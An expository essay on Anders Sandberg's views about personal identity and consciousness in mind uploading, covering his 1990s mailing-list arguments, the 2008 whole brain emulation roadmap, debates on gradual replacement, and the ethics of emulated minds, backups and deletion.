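# Anders Sandberg on personal identity and consciousness in mind uploading

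## The two questions about uploading, and Sandberg's answer in 1996

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying or moving a human mind onto a computer. It would begin with a scan of a person's brain and end with a whole brain emulation, a software model of that brain detailed enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The resulting mind is called an upload. Philosophers disagree about what would happen to the person whose brain was scanned.

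Anders Sandberg, born in 1972, is a Swedish computational neuroscientist and futurist, and a former senior research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He has argued publicly about uploading since the 1990s, when he chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology). He has arranged for cryonic preservation after his legal death (storage at very low temperature in the hope of later revival), so whether a reconstructed mind would be him is a practical question for him as well as a philosophical one.

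### Two questions and three procedures

To work out whether a person would survive uploading, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. The answers can differ, since an upload might be conscious and still be somebody new.

The answers may also depend on the method. In destructive scan-and-copy, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer and load the data into a simulation, leaving only the upload. Non-destructive copying would leave the original person alive alongside the upload. It would require imaging living neurons and synapses in fine detail, and Chalmers saw no such technology coming soon. Gradual replacement would swap the parts of a living brain one at a time for artificial parts with the same function. In the version Chalmers describes,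 a tiny device attaches to a neuron, models its behaviour, takes its place and moves on to another, until no neurons are left.

The question about consciousness is whether an upload would have subjective experience, also called phenomenal consciousness. Functionalists think that mental states are determined by their causal role, not by the material that carries them. Most of them accept multiple realizability, which means that the same mental state can occur in neurons or in silicon. Biological theorists deny that anything non-living could be conscious. Chalmers sides with the functionalists and argues from a case in which a patient's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts. If each part does exactly what the old neuron did, the patient behaves normally throughout and reports no change. Consciousness then either vanishes at one tiny replacement, fades while the patient sincerely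 insists that nothing is different, or stays. Chalmers finds the last by far the most plausible. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do, so someone who rejects that assumption need not accept its conclusion.

Even complete success here would leave the question about identity open. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. The twin is exactly similar to Chalmers but not numerically identical to him, meaning that they are not one and the same person. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive.

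In a hypothetical case of non-destructive copying, a machine scans a sleeping woman without harming her. An hour later, she wakes on a couch in the clinic and her upload wakes in a computer. Both remember the morning, including breakfast and the walk to the appointment. If both are conscious, which of them took that walk?

Those who think personal identity depends on a living body will say that the woman on the couch is the person from that morning. Others think it depends on psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits, which connects the person that morning to both the woman and the upload. Closest-continuer theorists identify the earlier person with whichever later being is most closely related to her. On their view, the upload is a copy while the woman lives, but might have been her if she had died during the scan.

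Chalmers uses cases like this to construct an argument against destructive scan-and-copy. If the upload is not the woman when she wakes beside it, it is hard to see how destroying her brain could have turned it into her. So the destructive procedure kills the patient. Anyone who hopes to survive it has to reject either the premise that the upload is not the woman when she wakes beside it or the inference from that case to the destructive one. In 1996 Sandberg rejected the premise.

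### The exchange with Broderick

The Extropians mailing list was an email forum where transhumanists argued about such cases for years. In October 1996 a member named James Rogers wrote that uploading would only start a second thread of consciousness, while the person's own thread stayed in the brain. The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick (1996) agreed. He found it obvious that a copy of a functioning person, made without destroying the original, is another person. He would "mutter a very rude word and go home" if someone offered him a lethal injection in exchange for a perfect copy, or for a hundred of them.

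Twelve hours later, on 1 November, Sandberg (1996) asked why this should be obvious. He wrote that it was "just a matter of how you define yourself or people in general", and added, "I prefer to define myself as a system that honestly thinks it is me."

Broderick had also attacked the physicist Frank Tipler, who theorised in *The Physics of Immortality* that computers in the far future could resurrect the dead by emulating them. Tipler held that a perfect atom-for-atom emulation of a person is that person, even if someone builds it 100 billion years from now. Broderick called this sophistry. Sandberg called it "just some weird ontology". He argued that if one accepts "platonic materialism", the "No Clone Theorem" implies that a perfect emulation "probably would *be* you in a strict ontological". The archived message breaks off there.

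Under the no-cloning theorem, no machine can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Wootters and Zurek (2025) derive this in a few lines in *The no-cloning theorem*. Suppose a machine turns a particle in state |A⟩ into two particles in that state, |A⟩|A⟩, and does the same for |B⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the machine receives the superposition a|A⟩ + b|B⟩, it must output a|A⟩|A⟩ + b|B⟩|B⟩. Two genuine copies would be (a|A⟩ + b|B⟩)(a|A⟩ + b|B⟩), which includes the cross terms |A⟩|B⟩ and |B⟩|A⟩ that the machine's output lacks. Perfect copying works only for states that are orthogonal, meaning perfectly distinguishable, and then only with a copier built for that set.

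This does not establish Tipler's conclusion, because a ban on making duplicates does not entail that a duplicate, if there were one, would be the original. The missing step has to come from the "platonic materialism", and a later post gives some idea of what Sandberg meant by it. On 12 February 1997 he discussed a scenario in which other universes already exist and a simulation does not create them. Sandberg (1997) wrote that if he were convinced of this picture, he would "accept the 'No Clone Theorem'" and say that he and his emulation were the same being for as long as they were identical. Accepting a theorem of physics does not normally depend on accepting a metaphysical view, so perhaps he was using the name for a principle about identity, or confusing the two. Others on the list used the name in its standard sense. Mitchell Porter (1997), for example, stated the quantum theorem correctly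 in *Quantum uploads and fast minds* and thought that uploading would remain possible even if minds were quantum states, since approximate copying and quantum teleportation are both allowed.

Sandberg did not commit himself to Tipler's premise, whereas another member, John K Clark (1996), called the identity claim "self evidently true" without qualification in *Tipler and Uploading*. In a second message of 12 February, Sandberg (1997) discussed the roboticist Hans Moravec's belief that one could find a mind in any object with a clever enough interpretation. He agreed with the idea but added that the ontology could be wrong, and he hoped that Moravec would not end up like Tipler, "seduced by his personal philosophy".

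The defence would in any case do little to show that the upload of the woman in the clinic is her. The upload is software that behaves as her brain does, but it is not in the same quantum state as her brain, and within a second of waking the two are having different experiences. An argument that the upload is her has to rely on Sandberg's definition of himself.

That definition also leaves the question about consciousness unanswered. If "thinks" describes a functional state, an upload with no experience at all could qualify as Sandberg. Three hours after his reply to Broderick, Sandberg (1996) asked in the same thread whether consciousness is information, a property of information processing, or something else, and said only that this was hard. In July 2001, Sandberg (2001) told the list that he believed in functionalism.

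### Testing the definition

Neither man examined the definition in the exchange. The analysis here comes from outside it, and its conclusions about what Sandberg could accept are inferred from his other posts.

The wording is circular. Any system that can think of itself thinks that it is itself, so "thinks it is me" has to mean "thinks it is Anders Sandberg", which presupposes some understanding of who Anders Sandberg is. Even if we assume that understanding, three awkward cases remain.

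At one o'clock, the woman on the couch and her upload each honestly think that they are the person who ate breakfast that morning. By a definition of Sandberg's type, both are right. But they cannot both be numerically identical to that person, because they would then be identical to each other, and one is in a clinic while the other is in a computer.

Sandberg could accept this case because he was prepared to give up the one-to-one requirement. In March 1997 a correspondent objected that he would not control his copy's actions, so the copy could not be him. Sandberg (1997) replied in *The Most Basic Question*, "There would simply be two of you." He distinguished a person's current conscious thread from the person, understood as certain memories, personality and goals. After the fork there would be two threads and one person, though he admitted that "we need a better terminology here". This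 is branching identity, the view that one person can continue as two or more later people with an equal claim to the shared past. They can be the same person in roughly the way that two printed books can be the same novel. Sandberg had already complained on 1 November that people in the debate confuse numerical identity with ontological and personal identity.

With this distinction, Sandberg and Broderick may no longer be talking about the same thing. On 5 November Broderick (1996) set out his position more fully: physical continuity and continuity of brain processes together let us believe that whoever wakes tomorrow is the one who fell asleep tonight. He did not doubt that machines could be conscious. He was even comfortable with an idea from Greg Egan's fiction, in which a crystal implanted in the brain mirrors its every state until surgeons can remove the brain without loss. But he refused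 to die because a double existed elsewhere, and said he would go "kicking and screaming". Sandberg's distinction grants that the double is another thread, but it gives Broderick no reason to care less about his own, which a lethal injection would end. In Chalmers's terms, Sandberg rejects the first step of the argument only by giving "same person" a looser sense than it has in the argument.

A sincere impostor is a harder case for Sandberg. After a psychotic episode or some future tampering with memory, a stranger might honestly believe that he is Anders Sandberg, and the word "honestly" excludes only liars. Broderick touched on the problem when he said that someone could fool him into thinking his consciousness had carried over, and that he would rather not be deceived that way. In November 1997 another list member, Brent Allsop, raised the point with Sandberg directly. Allsop was responding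 to a web page called "The Calculus of Identity", on which, according to Sandberg's post of 6 November, Sandberg gave each system its own "self-function". He identified with his actions, while others might identify with their ideas or their bodies. Surely, Allsop asked, such opinions can be mistaken?

It is difficult to see how Sandberg could accept the stranger. He would do better to require that the belief have a suitable causal link to the original mind. Four days before the exchange with Broderick, Sandberg (1996) had described himself in *Action and identity* as a bundle of causally connected events with some qualities in common. The stranger's belief has no suitable causal link to that bundle, whereas an upload's belief would come from it through the scan. The added condition therefore excludes the stranger, but Sandberg's view then depends mostly on causal descent from the original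 mind, which makes it close to an ordinary theory of psychological continuity.

The definition may also exclude Sandberg himself. If he develops severe dementia and no longer has any belief about who he is, he fails the test, though his body and much of his brain carry on. (He also fails it in dreamless sleep, unless a standing disposition to think he is Sandberg is enough.) But in the same October post he rejected any sharp line between "me" and "not-me" in favour of a gradual decrease of selfness. He was also relaxed about change. In 1999 he wrote that his future self might drop science to surf in Western Australia, and when someone asked about his deepest desire, Sandberg (1999) answered that it could change, since he saw himself as "a continuing process". In a discussion of cryonics, Sandberg (1997) suggested that an almost correctly rebuilt brain would organise itself into something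 very similar to the original person. On this graded view, the patient with dementia is Sandberg to a reduced degree. The view is coherent, though many people would find it harsh, but it doesn't match the sentence of 1 November, which doesn't allow for degrees.

### A settled view or a debating move

Sandberg's wording looks improvised. In *Upload rehearsal?*, on 22 October 1996, Sandberg (1996) identified himself with what he does and not with what he is. Six days later he called himself the causal bundle and a "verb", and conceded that his philosophy was "still somewhat fuzzy". On 1 November he described himself as a system with an honest belief, and by March 1997 as "a mapping A acting on the universe". In September 1997 he described the "pattern-identity camp", which holds that the arrangement of atoms makes a person who they are, in a passage that Hagbard Celine (1997) quoted back to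 him. He endorsed pattern identity outright in 2001. These descriptions are not equivalent. A perfect mimic might act exactly as Sandberg does without believing that he is Sandberg, while the deluded stranger has that belief but does not act like him.

Sandberg continued to hold the claim he made just before the definition, that the answer depends on how one chooses to define oneself. He introduced it with "As I love to point out", and his archived posts do make the point repeatedly. In August 1996 Sandberg (1996) had already suggested that identity might not exist outside our minds, and that the concept works well in everyday life but breaks down in edge cases. In October he called the clone question "just a matter of personal philosophy". In June 2002 Sandberg (2002) told a newcomer who thought of himself as a physical system that what constitutes "me" is a matter of personal preference,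 not truth. His much later remark that identity may be overrated belongs to the same line of thought.

Sandberg still used self-report in 2001, but for a different purpose. When someone asked that July how we would know that an upload had worked, and proposed that the family should judge, Sandberg (2001) thought it better to ask the upload whether it feels as it did before. Pressed on whether that made it the original, he replied that this was "a completely separate issue with no real answer". The honest belief that had defined him in 1996 was by then only a test of whether the result would be acceptable to the person being uploaded. The 1996 definition is best read as a debating move in support of his settled view that there was no fact behind Broderick's "obviously".

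That view is in tension with his definite claims about what copies owe and are owed. Sandberg (1999), in *Meta-selves*, wrote that "your copies have the same rights as you", and he objected to editing a copy's mind even before it was first run. He also treated the law of copies as an open choice in Sandberg (2001), *Copy Rights*, an entry for the fictional universe Orion's Arm. It lists several rival legal systems, including one in which only the collective of copies has rights and erasing a single copy is just vandalism. But when he spoke for himself in March 1997, Sandberg (1997), in *Who is Who?*, proposed that copies divide their property equitably, renegotiate their marriages and all accept punishment for crimes in their shared past. That rule applies however a copy defines itself. If the woman in the clinic had robbed a shop at ten in the morning, her upload would be guilty too, even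 if it sincerely thought of itself as someone who came into existence after noon.

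## The 2008 roadmap: consciousness and identity as separate tests of success

On the mailing list Sandberg had mostly taken uploading for granted and argued about what would follow from it. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute held a two-day workshop in Oxford on whether uploading was feasible. The participants came from neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They set aside theory of mind, identity and ethics, expecting those discussions to go better once people understood the brain more fully. A year later Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then the institute's director, published the results as a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). In their criteria for success, they returned to the philosophy that the workshop had set aside.

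Their definition requires an emulation to match how the brain changes state as well as what it outputs. Suppose that a brain in state x(t) receives an input I, moves to the state f(I, x(t)) and produces the output g(x(t)). Another system simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its update rule also matches f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

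No model could meet this standard exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow without limit. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload could then choose a different lunch from the original, as long as the original might have chosen that lunch too.

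### The ladder and its top rungs

The criteria are arranged in ascending levels, starting with an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines them (2). An emulation at level 3 produces activity typical of a brain, such as slow-wave sleep, and at level 4 it shows the full range of behaviour and learning of its species. At level 5 it resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Even the lowest levels are hard to reach. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, mapping a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took hundreds of scientists six years, and researchers expect mapping a mouse's brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

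Three criteria share the top of the ladder:

- **6a, social role.** The emulation can fill a particular role, such as a normal human job, and other people accept it there. In the limiting case it passes a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell which of the two is answering them.
- **6b, mind.** The emulation has subjective experiences of the kind that the original brain would have had, and so is as conscious as any ordinary person.
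- **6c, personal identity.** The emulation carries on the original mind. It may do so by being numerically identical to the original person or by being what Sandberg and Bostrom call a "surviving continuer".

Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how these three relate to one another, or how far levels 4 and 5 would entail them. They also use the term "person emulation" inconsistently. Early in the roadmap they define it as a mind emulation of a particular mind, which makes it conscious by definition, but in the table it is another name for 6a, which an unconscious system could satisfy.

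An upload can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose the woman scanned at noon is an accountant, and her upload does the accounts so well that clients of twenty years notice no difference. The upload meets the social criterion. If biological theorists are right, it has no experiences and fails the test for consciousness. If functionalists are right, it passes that test, but the original woman is still alive, and whether the upload is her remains an open question. For a closest-continuer theorist, the answer would depend on whether she had survived the scan, even though the software would be the same either way.

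An upload could also keep the person's identity without being able to fill their social role. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an upload made from the brain alone would lack whatever the spinal cord had learned, and might be essentially paralysed for months of subjective time. The accountant's upload might then be unable to work, but they doubt that the paralysis would threaten personal identity, since people with spinal injuries remain who they are.

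The wording of 6c allows for branching, because a "surviving continuer" need not be numerically the same person. It comes closer to Damien Broderick's worry than anything Sandberg wrote in 1996. Sandberg and Bostrom add that an emulation meeting this criterion would be "an object of prudentially rational self-concern" for the brain about to be emulated. This means the woman would have the same kind of reason to care about her upload's future as she has to care about her own. Broderick refused the lethal injection because he thought he had no such reason, and an upload's honest belief that it was Broderick would not have given him one.

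Sandberg was also more cautious than he had been when writing about Frank Tipler. He and Bostrom thought that an atom-for-atom material copy of a brain would appear to meet all their criteria, "possibly excepting those for 6c". They did not explain the exception, but a natural reason is that many theories of identity depend on history, which a copy does not share with the original. A perfect copy would still have the same experiences as the original if mental properties supervene on physical ones, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference.

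Their other evidence about identity comes from people whose brain activity has been interrupted. A scan records the brain's structure but not what the brain holds only as ongoing activity, so an upload would probably not remember the last moments before the scan. They argue that such a gap need not destroy the person, because coma patients wake up as themselves, and so do some people whose brain activity stops for a time when they nearly drown in cold water. This is good evidence against the view that a person is an unbroken stream of activity. It is weaker evidence about uploading, since in all these cases the same brain starts up again.

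### Which assumptions each rung needs

In the roadmap's list of assumptions, Sandberg and Bostrom hold that emulation up to and including the social criterion does not seem to depend on any strong metaphysical claim. They call physicalism, the view that everything supervenes on the physical, "convenient but not necessary", because some non-physicalist theories would also let mental properties appear in an emulation. Chalmers, for example, thinks that consciousness is a further fact, which a complete physical description leaves out, but that any system with the right causal organisation would have it.

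The criterion for consciousness requires multiple realizability. If experience can occur only in living neurons, no software will be conscious, however well it performs tasks such as accounting.

Scale separation, which means that large-scale processes do not depend on the details of much smaller ones, already matters at much lower levels of success. An engineer can predict how a computer will handle bits without following each electron, but turbulent fluids allow no such shortcut. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one suitable cut-off somewhere between atoms and the whole organ. Perhaps a simple model of each synapse could replace a model of its chemistry. Most of the workshop's participants expected the cut-off to lie between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals within cells, which would require scanning at a resolution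 of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants thought that early emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off. Mandelbaum (2022) later argues in *Everything and more* that optimism about emulation may be misplaced.

This assumption is not enough to meet the criterion for consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom define the cut-off by function, as the level below which details make no difference to how the larger system works. Similarly, they require that a computer can calculate the brain's activity, or that any uncomputable part has no relevant effect on behaviour. An upload that meets these conditions could do the woman's job. But if experience depended on a detail that made no difference to behaviour, the emulators could leave it out and still meet the conditions.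 The upload would then lack consciousness, and no one could tell. Ruling this out requires assuming functionalism, the view that experience follows function.

They name no assumption for identity. Multiple realizability would not be enough, since it concerns kinds of mental state, and the woman and her upload could have states of exactly the same kind while being two people. The criterion requires a theory of identity on which a causal chain that runs through a scanner counts as preserving identity.

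### Apparent success as evidence

The result is a pragmatic form of functionalism. Engineers can copy the parts of a brain and the local rules for how they interact, and postpone the question of how these produce a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom think someone could know every component and interaction without gaining any insight into consciousness. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013), Sandberg described the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". He told the mailing list in 2001 that he was a functionalist, but a reader of the roadmap who rejects functionalism can still agree with him as far as the social criterion.

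Sandberg and Bostrom also hoped that the engineering would help answer philosophical questions. They wrote that enough apparent success would provide "persuasive evidence for multiple realizability", though how persuasive it would be depends on the audience.

Some opponents think that consciousness involves something ordinary computers cannot reproduce. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, for example, have proposed that quantum effects in the brain are essential to it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very unlikely that an emulation would need these effects, partly because one estimate suggests they decay about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons work. If the opponents are right, an emulation on a conventional computer should go wrong somewhere, so an upload that behaved just like the woman would be strong evidence against their view.

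The philosopher John Searle is harder to persuade, because he thinks a system could do everything a person does by manipulating symbols and still understand nothing. He and the functionalist both predict that an accurate upload will greet its husband, complain about its knee and insist that it is conscious, because that is what the woman's brain would have made her do. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first, and this behaviour is equally probable on both. Apparent success would therefore support multiple realizability by eliminating some of its rivals, but not Searle's view. It would be much better evidence about memory or skill, since doing the right things for the right internal reasons is arguably all there is to having a memory or a skill.

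A functionalist can reply that an emulation does more than behave like the person. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, it shares the brain's internal dynamics, so the upload's complaint about its knee has the same pattern of causes as the woman's. This excludes the clever mimic, but Searle's side can answer that a simulated rainstorm shares the dynamics of a storm without getting anyone wet. Chalmers accepts this about rain but thinks consciousness is more like computation, since a simulated computer really is a computer. He bases this on his argument about gradual replacement, not on observing uploads, because, as he says, there is no "consciousness meter". He expects that people whose friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced will come to accept them as conscious, but people would come to believe this even if Searle were right.

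More recent work has not closed the gap. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, says a successful brain prosthesis should preserve a subjective sense of self, but concedes that the tests for this depend heavily on assumptions in the philosophy of mind. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes functional tests as a guide to how faithful an emulation has to be. Such tests can detect a missing memory, but not a missing experience that has no effect on the upload's behavior. After the roadmap, Sandberg responded to this kind of ignorance with his principle of analogy, a rule for treating emulations whose moral status is uncertain.

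### Gradual replacement

The roadmap concentrates on destructive scanning, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered technologically simplest. In an appendix, they write that gradual replacement "might assuage fears of loss of consciousness and identity" but looks very hard to do. The equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it seamlessly at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone with technology that good could also use it to take a dead brain apart and scan the pieces. They therefore thought gradual replacement unlikely to come first, though people might eventually prefer it if non-destructive scanning turned out impossible.

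A footnote then qualifies this reassurance by citing Searle's argument that replacement would gradually remove conscious experience while the behaviour continued. It also cites Derek Parfit's "physical spectrum", which it describes as a series of cases leading from one person to another who is clearly somebody else. That description better fits Parfit's combined spectrum, in which a person's cells and psychology both change step by step. In the physical spectrum, the new cells duplicate the old ones, so the psychology stays the same throughout, and it is much less clear that anyone has been lost by the end. Gradual replacement with parts that work identically resembles the physical spectrum. The footnote is right that small steps do not guarantee survival, but Parfit's example gives less reason for alarm than the footnote suggests.

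Keith Wiley and Randal Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that even if gradual replacement calms people's fears, it gives them no better reason to be calm than destructive scan-and-copy does. They are responding to people who accept that both procedures work perfectly but still think that gradual replacement saves the patient and scan-and-copy kills her. Koene attended the 2007 workshop, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not make this argument in the roadmap.

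Wiley and Koene begin with an imaginary procedure between the two. Billions of artificial neurons settle beside the woman's own, learn what each one does and take over all at once when a surgeon flips a switch. In a second version, the surgeon instead freezes and scans her brain at that moment and uses the scan to build the same artificial brain, identical to the last atom, on the other side of the room. The obvious difference is distance, but replacement inside the skull also moves each neuron's job to a device about 10 to 100 microns away, and over the whole brain these shifts add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. If distance mattered, there would have to be either an exact distance at which she stopped surviving or a range in which the new brain was, say, 30 per cent her and 70 per cent somebody new. They find both absurd when the physical product is the same every time.

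Wiley and Koene make the same argument about speed. To replace a brain in 100 days, the devices would have to take over about 10,000 neurons every second, and to do it in a day, about a million. The view they are attacking implies that survival turns into death somewhere along this range, even though the result is the same down to the atom. They add that no measurement could ever detect a link between identity and speed, so the simpler theory leaves it out. Slow replacement is then equivalent to instant replacement, which is equivalent to scan-and-copy, so either a person survives all three or survives none. Wiley and Koene favor survival, and they recommend branching identity for non-destructive copying. But a pessimist could just as well use the equivalence to conclude that gradual replacement slowly kills people.

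The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replied in 2025 that speed matters to the survival of ordinary things. A tree that replaces its cells over decades remains the same tree, but if something destroyed all its cells and put new ones in their place in an instant, the result would be a new tree. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states bring about its later states from within. New parts can join this process, but they need time to become part of the object.

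Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as incorporated after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, at most 3 parts are new at any time, and the incorporated parts do 97 per cent of the causal work. At a rate of r parts per unit their share is 100 − 3r per cent, so it falls to 85 per cent at five parts per unit and 70 per cent at ten. When all the parts change at once the share is zero, and Weber takes the same to be true of scan-and-copy. If a person survives only as long as her "mental hardware" continues, she can survive gradual replacement but not all-at-once replacement or scan-and-copy.

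This is a good answer to the claim that there is no relevant difference. Wiley and Koene rely heavily on the end products being identical, and Weber points out that an exact duplicate with no causal connection to a person would not even be a candidate for being her. His positive case is weaker. It assumes that survival requires continuity of hardware, and those who accept psychological continuity through any reliable cause deny this. He also has to say how long a silicon neuron takes to become an old part. If an hour of activity is enough, then even at a million neurons a second only about 4 per cent of the brain is new at any moment, and a patient could go through the whole procedure in a day with hardly any loss of immanent causation. Weber accepts that there will be either a sharp cut-off somewhere or a range of cases where it is indeterminate whether the person survives. He thinks we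 already live with this for trees and cars, but admits it is much harder to accept about oneself.

If Weber is right, two artificial brains could be identical atom for atom and only one of them meet Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for identity. Telling which one does would require knowing how each was made, because examining the finished emulations would reveal no difference. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected the procedure that Weber thinks nobody survives to become available first, so the first patients would be offered that one.

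## Copies, backups and deletion: his writing from 2012 to 2020

Researchers will probably emulate animal brains before they attempt a human one, and some people hope that virtual mice could replace real ones in drug tests. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considered how to treat emulated animals and then extended the discussion to human uploads. He also wrote a chapter on software animals and babies for a 2014 book on uploading. One of the book's two editors was Damien Broderick, who had argued with him on the mailing list in 1996.

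In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recalls switching off his office computer one evening and realising that he was also deleting a neural network. He wondered whether he was killing something. He decided he wasn't, because the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he squashed by walking across the floor, but he thought a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

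### The principle of analogy

An accurate emulation of a mouse will squeal when someone pinches its tail, whether or not it feels anything. Sandberg didn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it, so he proposed a rule they could follow without knowing the answer.

Sandberg held that we should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as its biological original and "treat it correspondingly", as quoted in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* He called this the principle of analogy. He had been more tentative in a 2013 talk in New York, where he said that "perhaps" it would be best to assume this, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

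Sandberg's rule asks people only to accept that the emulated mouse could be conscious and to act accordingly. Laboratories can then consider how they would treat a real mouse, which they already have to do, instead of trying to settle whether the emulated one is conscious, which nobody can do. If a real mouse would need an anaesthetic before an operation, the emulated mouse should have a virtual one. Sandberg also suggested leaving the pain systems out of the simulation. He was still recommending this kind of caution in a 2015 TEDx talk in Oxford, according to the summary in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015).

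The rule works without a definition of suffering, because whatever suffering turns out to be in a mouse, we are to allow for the same thing in the emulation. When readers discussed a draft of the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Ethics of brain emulation*, one had trouble taking it seriously because it never defined the term. Another pointed out that Sandberg admits in the draft that we don't yet understand what suffering is.

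But the rule depends on comparing a simulation with its original, and some simulations don't have one. In *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, a post on his blog Andart II, Sandberg discusses CyberChild, a model with only 21 neurons in each brain region. It worried him more than its size would suggest, because the regions formed a fairly complex network. He thought it was in a sense more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a problem-solving model with 2.5 million neurons and hardly any body. Neither model copies a particular brain, so it is unclear which creature's treatment should be the standard.

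The standard may also be too low. Laboratories routinely kill mice when an experiment ends, so by analogy they could delete emulated mice if they did it painlessly. Anyone who thinks we treat real mice badly will think the rule permits too much.

### Protecting software that feels nothing

The main objection to the principle of analogy is that, if emulations have no experiences, following it makes people spend time and money protecting something that nobody can harm.

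Sandberg's partial answer was to compare treating emulations well to treating dolls well, which may not be obligatory but is compassionate. In the blog post he added that he was agnostic about whether something needs experiences to be a moral patient, meaning something we ought to treat with care for its own sake. He noted that some environmental ethicists extend this status to species and natural environments. He also worried that once researchers had decided simulations don't matter morally, many of them would have a motive to maintain that view.

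A simple calculation, which is not part of Sandberg's rule, shows when caution is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the emulated mouse can suffer, H the harm of operating without painkillers if it can, and E the effort of providing them. Painkillers are justified when p × H is greater than E. If they take only a few lines of code, E is close to zero, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mouse can suffer is enough to justify them.

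With human emulations, C can be very large. Sandberg expected that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which we would have a duty to look after. If ethics forbids pulling the plug on a biological human in the same condition, he wrote, "we are forbidden from doing the same to the emulation". He foresaw large numbers of emulated patients who would use significant resources, add nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure. Under the calculation, those resources might go instead to patients who certainly feel pain. The principle of analogy rules this out, because it requires the same treatment however small p is. Sandberg raised the problem himself, but the comparison with dolls does little to resolve it, since looking after a doll takes almost no resources.

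Michael Cook, MercatorNet's editor, thinks this reasoning refutes itself. If concern for suffering leads from animal rights to enforceable rights for software, he argues, we should ask whether we have understood animal rights properly. This argument persuades only readers who already find rights for software absurd, and a functionalist has no reason to. A harder point to answer is Cook's passing remark that a virtual hamster would be useful for testing a drug because it would register pain and nausea. Leaving out the pain systems would make the test harmless, but researchers could not then find out whether the drug hurts.

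In New York, Sandberg cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argued in 2003 that it would be deeply unethical to create conscious software that can suffer. Metzinger thought the earliest such systems would resemble infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits, and no ethics committee would approve the creation of such infants. Sandberg thought that careful and compassionate researchers could go ahead. But his principle seems to support Metzinger's view, at least for human emulations. If we may not create a brain-damaged child for research, then by analogy we may not create an emulation that is likely to be brain-damaged, however well we would look after it.

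The cautious assumption also depends on who is deciding. It is safer for a laboratory to assume that an upload is conscious, because it might otherwise torture someone, but safer for a patient considering destructive scan-and-copy to assume that the upload might not be conscious, because she might otherwise give up her life for nothing. Live Science describes the procedure as equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. The two assumptions don't conflict, because both guide conduct under uncertainty, but it follows that nobody can use the principle of analogy as a reason to expect to survive.

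Sandberg hoped that a human emulation would eventually supply some evidence, because we could ask it whether it felt conscious or was in pain. He didn't think reasoning alone would settle the question: "We have to build these systems." But Searle would expect an upload that felt nothing to give the same answers.

### Partial deaths

The principle of analogy cannot solve the problem that backups create. Nobody can save a biological human to a file and restore her later, so there is no established treatment to apply to emulations. Sandberg told Live Science that stopping, deleting and restoring emulations "confuses many ethical systems".

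He explained the confusion by asking why death is bad. It may involve suffering, and it always involves "the irreversible stopping of experience and identity". These losses come together for a biological person, but an emulation can undergo some of them without the others. Pausing it stops its experience reversibly. Deleting it and then restoring a backup ends one run of experience, while someone with the same past carries on. Sandberg called such cases "partial deaths" and said they "do not seem as bad". His example was an emulation that risks its life, is destroyed and comes back without its memories since the last backup.

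In New York, Sandberg discussed emulations whose existence was not worth experiencing, or who could not express their wishes, and asked whether we should delete them or store them indefinitely. For the emulation, an endless pause is no different from deletion, but if it is stored, someone might later repair the fault or change their mind.

It is harder to say what happens when someone deletes one instance and leaves others running. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's announcement of the paper, lists this among questions, many of which are unresolved or currently unresolvable. Sandberg's account of death suggests part of an answer. The surviving instances preserve the shared memories and character, but the deleted instance will have no more experiences, and whatever it learned after the copying is lost.

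Even that loss is uncertain if two instances receive the same inputs and run in perfect step. Some philosophers would count two streams of experience, so deleting one instance would end one of them. Others would say that identical processes produce a single stream, so nobody loses anything. In 1997 Sandberg was willing to say, on certain assumptions, that he and his emulation were the same being for as long as they were identical. That answer would no longer apply to instances with different inputs, which would soon diverge.

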